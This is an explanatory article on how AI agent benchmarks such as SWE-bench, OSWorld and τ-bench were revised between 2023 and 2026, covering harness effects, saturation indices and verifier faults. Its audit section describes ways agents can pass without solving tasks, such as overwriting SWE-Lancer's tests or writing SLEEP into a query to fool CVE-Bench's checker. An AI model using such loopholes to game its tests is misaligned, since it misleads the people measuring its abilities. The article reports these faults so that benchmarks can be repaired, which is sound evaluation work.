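# How agent benchmarks replaced one another from 2023 to 2026, and how progress was measured across them

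## What does an agent benchmark measure, and when is it saturated?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools, so that it can issue a command, read the result and choose the next command. Each task has an outcome that can be checked, such as a repaired bug or a completed experiment, and the score is the share of tasks the agent completes. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and forecasters combine them to estimate how fast AI is improving.

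Between 2023 and 2026, maintainers rarely left a leading suite (the set of tasks in one version of a benchmark) unchanged for long. They corrected, extended, withdrew or replaced suites, sometimes because models had come close to the maximum score and sometimes because faults had been found. To follow a trend across these changes, readers need to know what a single score measures and when a suite's scores no longer separate good models from better ones.

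### One bug, from prompt to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) built tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in public Python projects. In one example, a user had reported that Sphinx, a documentation generator, misformatted the keyword "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on.

The task consists of that report and an instruction to fix the problem. The environment is a copy of the Sphinx code from just before the human fix, plus the software needed to run it. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, received 1,558 lines of input: the report, some instructions, the files that the human programmers had edited, and a sample of the answer format. The answer had to be a patch, a file listing which lines to remove and add. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its new code behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas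 the human fix checks the setting first.

A program called the verifier then decides whether the attempt solved the task. It resets the code to its starting point, installs the project, adds the tests that came with the human fix, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. One Sphinx test generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's patch failed that test, so the task counts as unsolved, with no credit for finding the right function. The pass rate is the share of tasks that pass this check.

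SWE-Llama made its attempt in one go, without running anything, so it was not yet an agent. A model becomes an agent when it is given a harness, the software around it that provides tools, prompts, memory and limits (many papers call it a scaffold). A small harness called mini-SWE-agent offers little more than a command line and, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), leaves most of the organising to the model. Even this harness would have let SWE-Llama generate a page with the setting off, see the damage and try again. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore count the tools and the starting state of the files as part of an agent's input, alongside the text of the task.

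### Whose score is it?

If the tools are part of the input, a score measures the model and the harness together. The survey lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with mini-SWE-agent as the harness. The same model scored 63.2% in a fuller harness and 63.7% in its developer's own.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more gaps of this kind. On SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder suite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a shared harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's harness. Six leading models in the shared harness were within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness raised one model's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain that a model keeps no memory between steps, and that the harness controls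 which files and past results the model sees, how errors are returned to it, what is cut when the history grows too long, and when to stop. They also claim that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

The evidence for that stronger claim is weaker. Most of the gaps come from public leaderboards, where reasoning settings and retry limits can differ along with the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which three open-weight models each attempted the same 642 tasks in three harnesses. Scores in a model's best and worst harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of harness 0.3%. However, all three models solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little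 room for a better harness to raise scores. Models also don't always score higher in their developers' own harnesses. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), which come from the software that runs models in production, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both reached 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% and 69.8% in their developers' harnesses.

The harness effect varies in size and even in sign, so nobody can subtract it from a published score afterwards. Zhang and colleagues propose either running all the models in one named harness, or varying both the model and the harness and reporting both. Their proposal holds up even if their thesis is wrong.

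### What else gets into the number

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. Bug-fixing benchmarks are prone to it because the human fix is usually public. Jimenez and colleagues tested for it by comparing models' scores on bugs fixed before 2023 with their scores on later ones. Claude 2, when given the relevant files, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Most other models showed a similarly small difference, though scores that low leave little room for a large one. Dan and colleagues cut agents off from the internet during a run so that they can't look up the fix, but every fix in their suite is older than the models they tested, so the models may still have memorised some fixes in training.

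Verifiers can also be wrong. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that follows the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Some real tasks reject correct solutions, and others accept incorrect ones. One task in SWE-Bench Pro required the agent to fall back on an application's folder name. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample" because the human fix happened to strip the ending. Another task required a new cache, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never returned anything would have passed.

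Benchmark scores are also subject to sampling error, because a suite is a sample of the tasks somebody could have written. A pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. Each run is a sample too, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In the harness comparison by Dan and colleagues, the task, the model and the harness together left 65% of the variance in outcomes unexplained. Sampling error is largest in small suites. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 15 tasks from τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, and found that changing the harness moved its score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. Noise between single trials was 0.133, or two tasks.

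### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling, the highest score that the observed results suggest is reachable. If the top scores are indistinguishable but not yet near the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and it may separate models again once someone trains a better kind of model or repairs the tests. The definition doesn't use human performance, because models can exceed the human score and still differ clearly from one another.

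To put a number on this, they take the scores of the five best models. Write s₁ for the best score and s₅ for the fifth-best, both as fractions, and n for the number of tasks. The standard error of a single score s is

SE(s) ≈ √( s(1 − s) / m ), where m = n^α

and m is an "effective" number of tasks. By default α is 0.5, which makes m the square root of n. The standard error of the gap between first and fifth combines the two:

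SE(gap) ≈ √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The normalised range R is the gap measured in units of that error, and the saturation index S follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues label S very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

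Take a suite of 500 tasks on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 77%.

| | α = 0.5 (the default) | α = 1 (all 500 tasks count) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tasks, m | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.3 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| S | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Label | very high | low |

Both columns use the same models, tasks and scores, but the default treats a suite of 500 tasks as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest would have almost no error and would hardly ever count as saturated. The default is reasonable for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, but it doesn't estimate the real uncertainty in any one of them.

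In the index's own sensitivity check, moving α from 0.5 to 1 leaves the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their label. The index can therefore support a claim that one suite is more saturated than another, but whether a suite counts as "saturated" depends heavily on α. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) already applies the index, with its default α and labels, to seven writing benchmarks.

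The label "low" can mislead too. Akhtar and colleagues treat top models as statistically alike, at the 95% level, when the gap between them is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. With all 500 tasks counted, that threshold is 5.1 points and the gap in the example is 3, so the models are alike in both columns, including the one marked "low". A gap exceeds the threshold only when R is above 1.96, or S is below about 0.02, so nearly everything in the "low" band is still a tie by the paper's own test. A task-by-task comparison might separate some of these pairs, because the formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. For a single suite, the gap, the number of tasks and the ordinary standard error are more informative than the label.

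The method's second weakness is that it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. The top model is therefore always at the ceiling, and S measures only how close the leading scores are to each other. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test of language models, gets an S of 0.99 although its leaders score about 79%. Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, gets a lower S of 0.92 although its leaders score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues call LiveBench a case of stagnation, but they need the raw scores to tell, because S doesn't show it.

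Conversely, S can be low for a suite that is almost solved. In Dan and colleagues' main results, the best system solved 99.4% of 642 tasks and the fifth-best solved 95.6%. Putting those figures into the formulas gives an S of about 0.47, or "moderate", even though the best system failed only four tasks. With α set to 1, S is practically zero. The ceiling is even harder to locate for agent suites, because faulty verifiers can hold it below 100%. If the verifiers reject every correct solution to a tenth of the tasks, agents that solve everything will all score 90%.

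### What sixty benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They started from 190 that appeared in 61 reports by model developers between January 2022 and November 2025, added some from widely cited papers, and kept those with clear scoring and usable leaderboards. They then added benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties. Only four of the 60 are agent suites: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a command line. So the findings are mostly about question-and-answer tests and apply to agents only by analogy.

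Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. That trend is modest and not statistically significant by itself, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed target brings the top models' scores closer together. Their data can't establish this because they compare old and new benchmarks at a single point in time.

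The other consistent predictor of saturation was size, and larger test sets were less saturated. Part of this effect comes from how the index is defined, because for the same scores a larger n gives a smaller error and so a lower S. Using more tasks is still good advice, because it makes smaller differences detectable.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a benchmark suite, but it is tentative because the age of benchmarks in the sample also varies with how their questions were written (crowdsourced sets tend to be old and fully synthetic ones new).

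The paper finds no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejects the idea that hiding the test data slows saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. Even if none of those four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, a split that large would occur by chance about once in fifteen tries. It is still unclear whether hiding test data helps. The question is pressing for agent benchmarks built from public code, because the solutions are online before the benchmark exists.

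## Which agent suites came first, and where did their scores start?

The six original suites, which later ones revised or replaced, came out between July 2023 and June 2024. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set agents tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office. A month later, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested models in eight smaller environments, from a command line to a card game. *SWE-bench* followed in October. In November, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) collected questions that most people could answer with a browser and some time. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents the mouse, keyboard and screen of a desktop computer, and *τ-bench* (2024) had them handle requests from simulated customers.

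The table describes each suite in its original form. All the scores are historical, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Suite | Tasks and their source | Verifier | Best opening score | Human score | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July 2023) | 812, written by its authors from 241 templates | Compares the answer with a reference, or inspects the website | 14.41% (GPT-4) | 78.24% | WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks |
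| AgentBench (August 2023) | 1,091 test tasks in eight environments, some adapted from older datasets | Differs by environment | 4.01 (GPT-4), an index and not a percentage | — | Suites that mostly covered one kind of environment in more depth |
| SWE-bench (October 2023) | 2,294, from issues in 12 Python projects | The project's own tests | 1.96% (Claude 2) | — | SWE-bench Verified, and versions in other languages |
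| GAIA (November 2023) | 466 questions, written by people | Near-exact match with one short answer | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 92% | Scores above 60% on its public questions by 2025 |
| OSWorld (April 2024) | 369, from its authors, forums, tutorials and guides | A script for each task that inspects the result | 12.24% | 72.36% | OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version |
| τ-bench (June 2024) | Airline and retail customer requests | Compares the outcome with a fixed ground truth | — | — | τ²-bench, which added telecom tasks |

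The best models scored from about 2% to 15%, while people scored from 72% to 92%. This left plenty of room for progress, but weak models were only part of the reason for the low scores.

### Where SWE-bench's tasks came from

SWE-bench's tasks come from issues and pull requests in open-source projects. An issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code, often with tests to show that the change works. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and dropped a task if the software wouldn't install or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

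This process needed little human work, so it could produce far more tasks than people could write by hand. But it included no human check that each issue contained enough information or that the tests would accept every correct fix.

It also produced an uneven mix of projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 tasks and SymPy, an algebra system, supplied 386, together more than half of the suite. Flask supplied 11. The mix affects the score because projects differ in difficulty. When Claude 2 received the files that needed editing, it solved 6.15% of the Django tasks and 1.94% of the SymPy tasks. Django's share was even larger in the later SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 231 Django tasks out of 500.

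A patch must pass both the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the bug is fixed, and the pass-to-pass tests, which already passed before the patch. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

In the median task, the human programmer's fix changed one function and about 15 lines in a codebase of roughly 400,000 lines, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit.

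### Why Claude 2 solved only 1.96%

Claude 2 had the best score in October 2023, solving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Like SWE-Llama in the Sphinx example, it wrote each patch in one go and wasn't working as an agent. The codebases were too long to fit in the model's input, so a keyword search called BM25 chose files that resembled the issue, and the model couldn't look for others.

At the input length that gave Claude 2 its best result, the search found at least one of the files that the human programmer had edited in only 35% of tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks when Jimenez and colleagues supplied those files directly, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code that the human fix hadn't touched. The patch format also caused trouble, since only 43% of Claude 2's attempts in the search setting produced a patch that could be applied to the code.

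Claude 2 failed more than nine times in ten even when it was given the right lines, so the model was the main limit. But it solved fewer than half as many tasks when it had to rely on the search. If a chart starts at 1.96% and continues with the scores of agents, the test conditions change after the first point, and part of the rise comes from giving models tools.

Scores also depended on the choice of tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks that was cheaper to run. Claude 2 scored 3.0% on it, compared with 2.0% on the full benchmark. The difference for any one model amounts to a few tasks, but all six models they compared scored higher on the subset.

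### What the other opening scores mean

WebArena has two reported starting scores for the best GPT-4 agent, 10.59% in the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) and 14.41% in the revised WebArena paper. The revised paper also shows that the score depends on the agent's instructions. Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the original instructions told agents to stop if they thought a task couldn't be done. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, GPT-4's success on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02% and its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

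AgentBench's 4.01 needs more explanation. A plain average over the eight environments would have given most weight to those where every model scored well, so Liu and colleagues divided each score by the average of all 27 models they tested:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (sᵢ / aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the model's score in environment i and aᵢ is the average score there. GPT-4 scored 42.4 on operating-system tasks, where the average was 10.8, for a ratio of 3.9. On web shopping it scored 61.1 against an average of 30.7, for a ratio of 2.0. The ratios average 4.01 over all eight environments, so GPT-4 did about four times as well as the typical model in the comparison.

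The index doesn't show how close GPT-4 was to a perfect score. If 100 is the maximum in each environment, a perfect system would score about 10. More than a third of that total would come from lateral-thinking puzzles, in which a model works out a hidden story by asking yes-or-no questions. The 27 models averaged only 3.5 on these puzzles, so one point there counts almost nine times as much as one point on shopping. Liu and colleagues fixed these weights for future models too, so a newer model's index still depends on how the 2023 models scored in each environment.

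AgentBench also tested whether models could follow a required format. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs ended because the model's output broke the format rules, and in a simulated household, 64.1% ended with an action that wasn't on the permitted list. These failures are weak evidence of whether the model could have planned the task, and a better harness might have caught some of them.

GPT-4's 15% score on GAIA involved human help. GPT-4 could use plugins, add-on tools for things like browsing and calculation, but a person had to select them, so Mialon and colleagues picked the ones they thought best for each question. They describe the result as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable, automatically chosen tools. Plugins changed or vanished from the store so often that the test was hard to repeat. Mialon and colleagues also tried AutoGPT, a harness that let GPT-4 choose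 its own tools, and found the results disappointing.

OSWorld's first score came closer to measuring an agent working alone. At each step, the agent received a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and then issued a mouse or keyboard command. It had up to 15 steps. The best score on tasks involving several applications was 6.57%. Xie and colleagues found that models misjudged where to click, repeated actions and got stuck when an unexpected window appeared.

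The human scores need similar care. In WebArena, five computer science students completed 78% of the 170 tasks they attempted, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, whereas GPT-4 attempted all 812 tasks. The human score isn't a ceiling, because people can fail feasible tasks. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the work incomplete, for example by giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. These errors don't support the claim in *WebATLAS* (2025) that the 78% is evidence that many WebArena tasks can't be done. GAIA's 92% is the estimated success rate of the annotators who checked the questions, and Mialon and colleagues similarly attribute the shortfall to careless mistakes.

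### Why the original suites needed replacing

Jimenez and colleagues proposed adding issues to SWE-bench that were newer than a model's training data, so that the model could not have trained on the issues' public solutions. But each addition would change the suite, so new scores would no longer be directly comparable with old ones.

Mialon and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by writing questions whose answers didn't appear in plain text online, and by keeping 300 of the 466 answers private. They still expected GAIA to decay as its questions leaked into training data and the web pages behind them disappeared. "Static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making", they wrote, and suggested replacing broken questions every year. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on 165 GAIA questions. Those questions and their answers are public, so contamination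 could have raised the score.

SWE-bench's tests caused a different problem, because programmers had written them to go with one particular fix. Some tests called a function that only the human fix created, and nobody else could guess its name. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests failed for that reason, but their filter would not catch tests that were too narrow in other ways, such as one that demanded a particular wording in an error message. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague issues and complicated software set-ups as the problems that led to SWE-bench Verified.

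WebArena and OSWorld avoided some of this by checking whether the agent had achieved the requested outcome, whatever route it took. Where an answer could take many forms, WebArena used GPT-4 to decide whether it matched the reference. This made the check more flexible, but it also meant that GPT-4 graded some of its own answers.

Pass/fail scoring lost less information in 2023 than it did later. Most of the failed patches that could be applied to the code didn't pass even one fail-to-pass test, so partial credit would have changed little. Partial credit becomes more useful once models come close to a full solution, and OSWorld and AgentBench's puzzles did allow it. Pass/fail scoring also doesn't measure the quality of patches that pass all the tests. Jimenez and colleagues warned that generated code was often less complete, efficient or readable than human code.

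Most of the tasks were also short. People took 110 seconds on average in WebArena, and between 6 and 17 minutes per question in GAIA. Once agents could reliably complete tasks of that length, these suites could not distinguish an agent that could work for twenty minutes from one that could work for a day. SWE-bench was also narrow because every task was in Python. Jimenez and colleagues called this a limitation and hoped to extend their method to other languages, which later suites did.

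τ-bench had to change partly because customer service involves two parties. In the original, only the agent could use tools. In τ²-bench, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, 114 new telecom tasks give the customer tools as well, so the agent may have to talk somebody through repairing their own phone. Revision hasn't removed all the faults. According to *J-tau* (2026), the benchmark still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome, and its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

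## Why were verified subsets made, and what did they change?

When an agent fails a SWE-bench task, the agent may be too weak or the task may be unfair. In early August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the suite, and it was unclear how much of the rest anyone could solve. This mattered to OpenAI because its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, used SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model can act on its own. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it was. OpenAI therefore worked with Jimenez and colleagues on a verified subset, whose tasks were checked by humans.

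### How developers checked 1,699 tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the three faults mentioned earlier: overly specific tests, vague issues, and complicated set-ups that could make tests fail regardless of the patch.

One task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The programmers decided to warn people that the setting would be removed. The test requires the exact wording of that warning, which they settled in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work instead would fail.

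To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and gave them 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294. Each recruit first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI staff had labelled. Three developers then independently reviewed each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer, and could note any other major problem.

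OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or noted another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the rule removed 68.3% in total, leaving about 540. From these, OpenAI chose 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and picking the rest at random. To address the set-up problems, it helped build a new testing system that runs each task in a container, a sealed package with the software the task needs.

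### Did the filter make the suite easier?

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on the new subset with several open-source harnesses. With the best of them, Agentless, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original suite. The model and the harness were the same, so the 17-point rise came entirely from the change in tasks. A chart that joins the two suites would wrongly show that rise as progress in AI.

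Part of the rise came from a shift towards shorter tasks. Tasks estimated to take more than an hour made up 22.2% of the reviewed sample but only 9% of Verified (45 of 500), even though OpenAI favoured long tasks when it chose the final set. By these figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed the filter, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This is probably because longer tasks involve larger changes, so their tests are more likely to check details missing from the issue description.

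By the published figures, having fewer long tasks explains at most 2.7 points of the rise. If GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks in the original suite, its whole 16% would have come from the 77.8% of tasks that take under an hour. With the same success rate on those shorter tasks, it would score 16% × 0.91 / 0.778, or 18.7%, on a suite where they make up 91% of the total. A shift among the shorter tasks, towards those that take under 15 minutes, could explain some more of the rise.

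OpenAI made a similar check by comparing scores within each difficulty band, averaged over the harnesses. Scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Lite did not rise this way, which suggests that Lite was simply an easier selection. OpenAI concludes that its own filter removed impossible tasks from every band.

The filter also removed tasks that agents could solve. It kept 31.7% of the tasks, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the verified subset, so if every removed task had been impossible, GPT-4o would have scored about 10.5% on the original suite. It scored 16%, so it must have solved roughly 8% of the removed tasks. If the fair tasks among them were as easy as the ones OpenAI kept, about a quarter of the removed tasks were fair, and if they were harder, the share was larger. The estimate is rough because OpenAI ran each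 harness only once. At least one reviewer objected to 68.3% of the tasks, but the share that was impossible was probably well below that. OpenAI itself calls the filter likely overzealous.

Verified was therefore a fairer test of coding ability and a somewhat easier one, because it left out most of the vague requests that are common in real software work.

### What the reviewers weren't asked

The reviewers rated whether tests would reject correct patches, but they could report tests that would accept incorrect patches only in a comment box. The subset was therefore much better protected against scores that were too low than against ones that were too high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in Verified without a correct patch. Correcting for this changed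 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

Not all developers ran the full 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the suite independently, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI itself runs 484 because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. Leaving them out barely changes a typical model's score. GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard, for example, would move by 0.1 points. Scores changed more in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits. They rose so much that its default chart now leaves out the older results. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the suite "Flawed". OpenAI stopped recommending Verified in 2026.

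### How large were the errors in other suites?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues looked for similar faults across agent benchmarks. They surveyed 17 that leading developers used or that had won academic awards, and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its items fall under three headings:

- **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The checks cover working tools, a clean environment for each run and a correct reference answer, and they require that the agent can't reach that answer.
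- **Outcome validity** means that the verifier accepts a result if and only if the agent has solved the task. The checks depend on the method. For example, a verifier that searches for a phrase should reject an agent that lists every possible answer.
- **Reporting** covers whether the developers publish their code, state known faults and give statistical uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues scored ten benchmarks, giving each one point per item satisfied. The benchmarks were SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The table shows the errors measured in five of them.

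| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes when the customer's request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any job |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
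| WebArena | The verifier ignores irrelevant extra text, and the model acting as judge accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. For KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an AI system had already produced, so the 31 points are an error in a published result. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could gain by cheating, and it doesn't show that any reported score was inflated. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, though some of its passes may have been correct refusals. The 38% makes the 35% very hard to interpret, but subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the size of the error.

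Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The verifier checked only for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so agents could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. That fault alone inflated scores by 32.5%. A second fault let agents contact a forbidden server directly instead of making the application do it, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs removed 33 points of overestimation. These repairs lowered scores, whereas SWE-bench Verified had raised them, so correcting a benchmark can move a trend line in either direction.

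### OSWorld was repaired in place

XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, kept the benchmark's faulty tasks and tried to fix them. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work by some ten people on more than 300 reported problems. The lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before first releasing them.

Many of the problems had appeared since then because some tasks used live websites, which had changed their layout or blocked automated visitors. A speed-testing site had removed the export button that one task needed. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the verifier accepted only one of two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them. XLANG Lab had also marked some requests as impossible because it hadn't thought of a solution. One was to change the background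 of a code editor, which can be done with an extension.

XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the verifiers and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores close. But Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that the July 2025 update had changed most of the instructions, and that later edits changed about another 10%. When a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise even if the agents haven't improved. XLANG Lab published new scores for many agents but no before-and-after comparison like the one for GPT-4o, so the size of this effect is unknown.

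An audit by Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks were broken, and estimated that this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on the 46 by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate holds only if UI-TARS would have solved every broken task. It is best read as an upper limit, which comes to 3.5 points over all 369 tasks.

The human comparison has a similar problem. XLANG Lab describes the best agent's score of 60.76% on OSWorld-Verified as 84.4% of human performance, but the human score it used, about 72%, dates from 2024, before the tasks were repaired. People would probably have scored higher on the repaired tasks, so the true ratio is probably lower.

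After the repairs, Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, and about 10% relied on live data from the internet. Most testers also leave out eight tasks that involve Google Drive, so some results cover 361 tasks and others cover 369.

### τ²-bench changed the test and then kept changing

τ²-bench's main addition was the telecom tasks, in which the customer has tools too. A program assembles them from small parts whose outcomes it can check, which makes it easier to control their difficulty. The simulated customer can act only through its tools and on what it can observe, so it is less likely to invent things. In *τ²-bench*, agents did markedly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could carry out every step themselves. A lower score on telecom than on the older airline and retail tasks can therefore reflect this extra difficulty.

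The older tasks changed as well. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training smaller models, used a later release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks and no changes to telecom. It averages all three into one τ² score. Two papers that both report "τ²-bench" may therefore have used different tasks.

Scores on Telecom are also getting close to the maximum. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 89% across 25 models with published scores, weighted toward stronger models.

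### OSWorld 2.0, and why 20.6% and 72.6% don't compare

By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. In June 2026, XLANG Lab replaced the suite with a harder one, *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, and has to revise it when a new email arrives. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services, so most tasks no longer depend on live sites. Two people completed each task to check it, and the team also looked for ways to cheat and for correct solutions the verifier would reject.

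Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, and there are two ways to score them. Full completion counts only the tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score averages the credit earned on each task. An agent that passed 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 89% and a full-completion score of zero.

Models can rank differently on partial score and full completion. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The chart in Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* uses full completion and keeps the partial scores separate.

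In June 2026, the best result was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for its new model in the *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, but the two results differ in much more than the model.

| | 20.6% | 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Score | Full completion | Partial score |
| Tasks | All 108 | A subset that works without internet access |
| Release of the suite | 24 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 |

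Claude Opus 4.8's partial score in the same June run was 54.8%. The scoring method alone therefore accounts for 34.2 of the 52 points between the two headline figures. The other 17.8 points reflect both any improvement in the model and the change of tasks and release. Steel.dev, a software company, warns on its leaderboard tracker, *OSWorld 2*, that the August release changed both the tasks and the grading.

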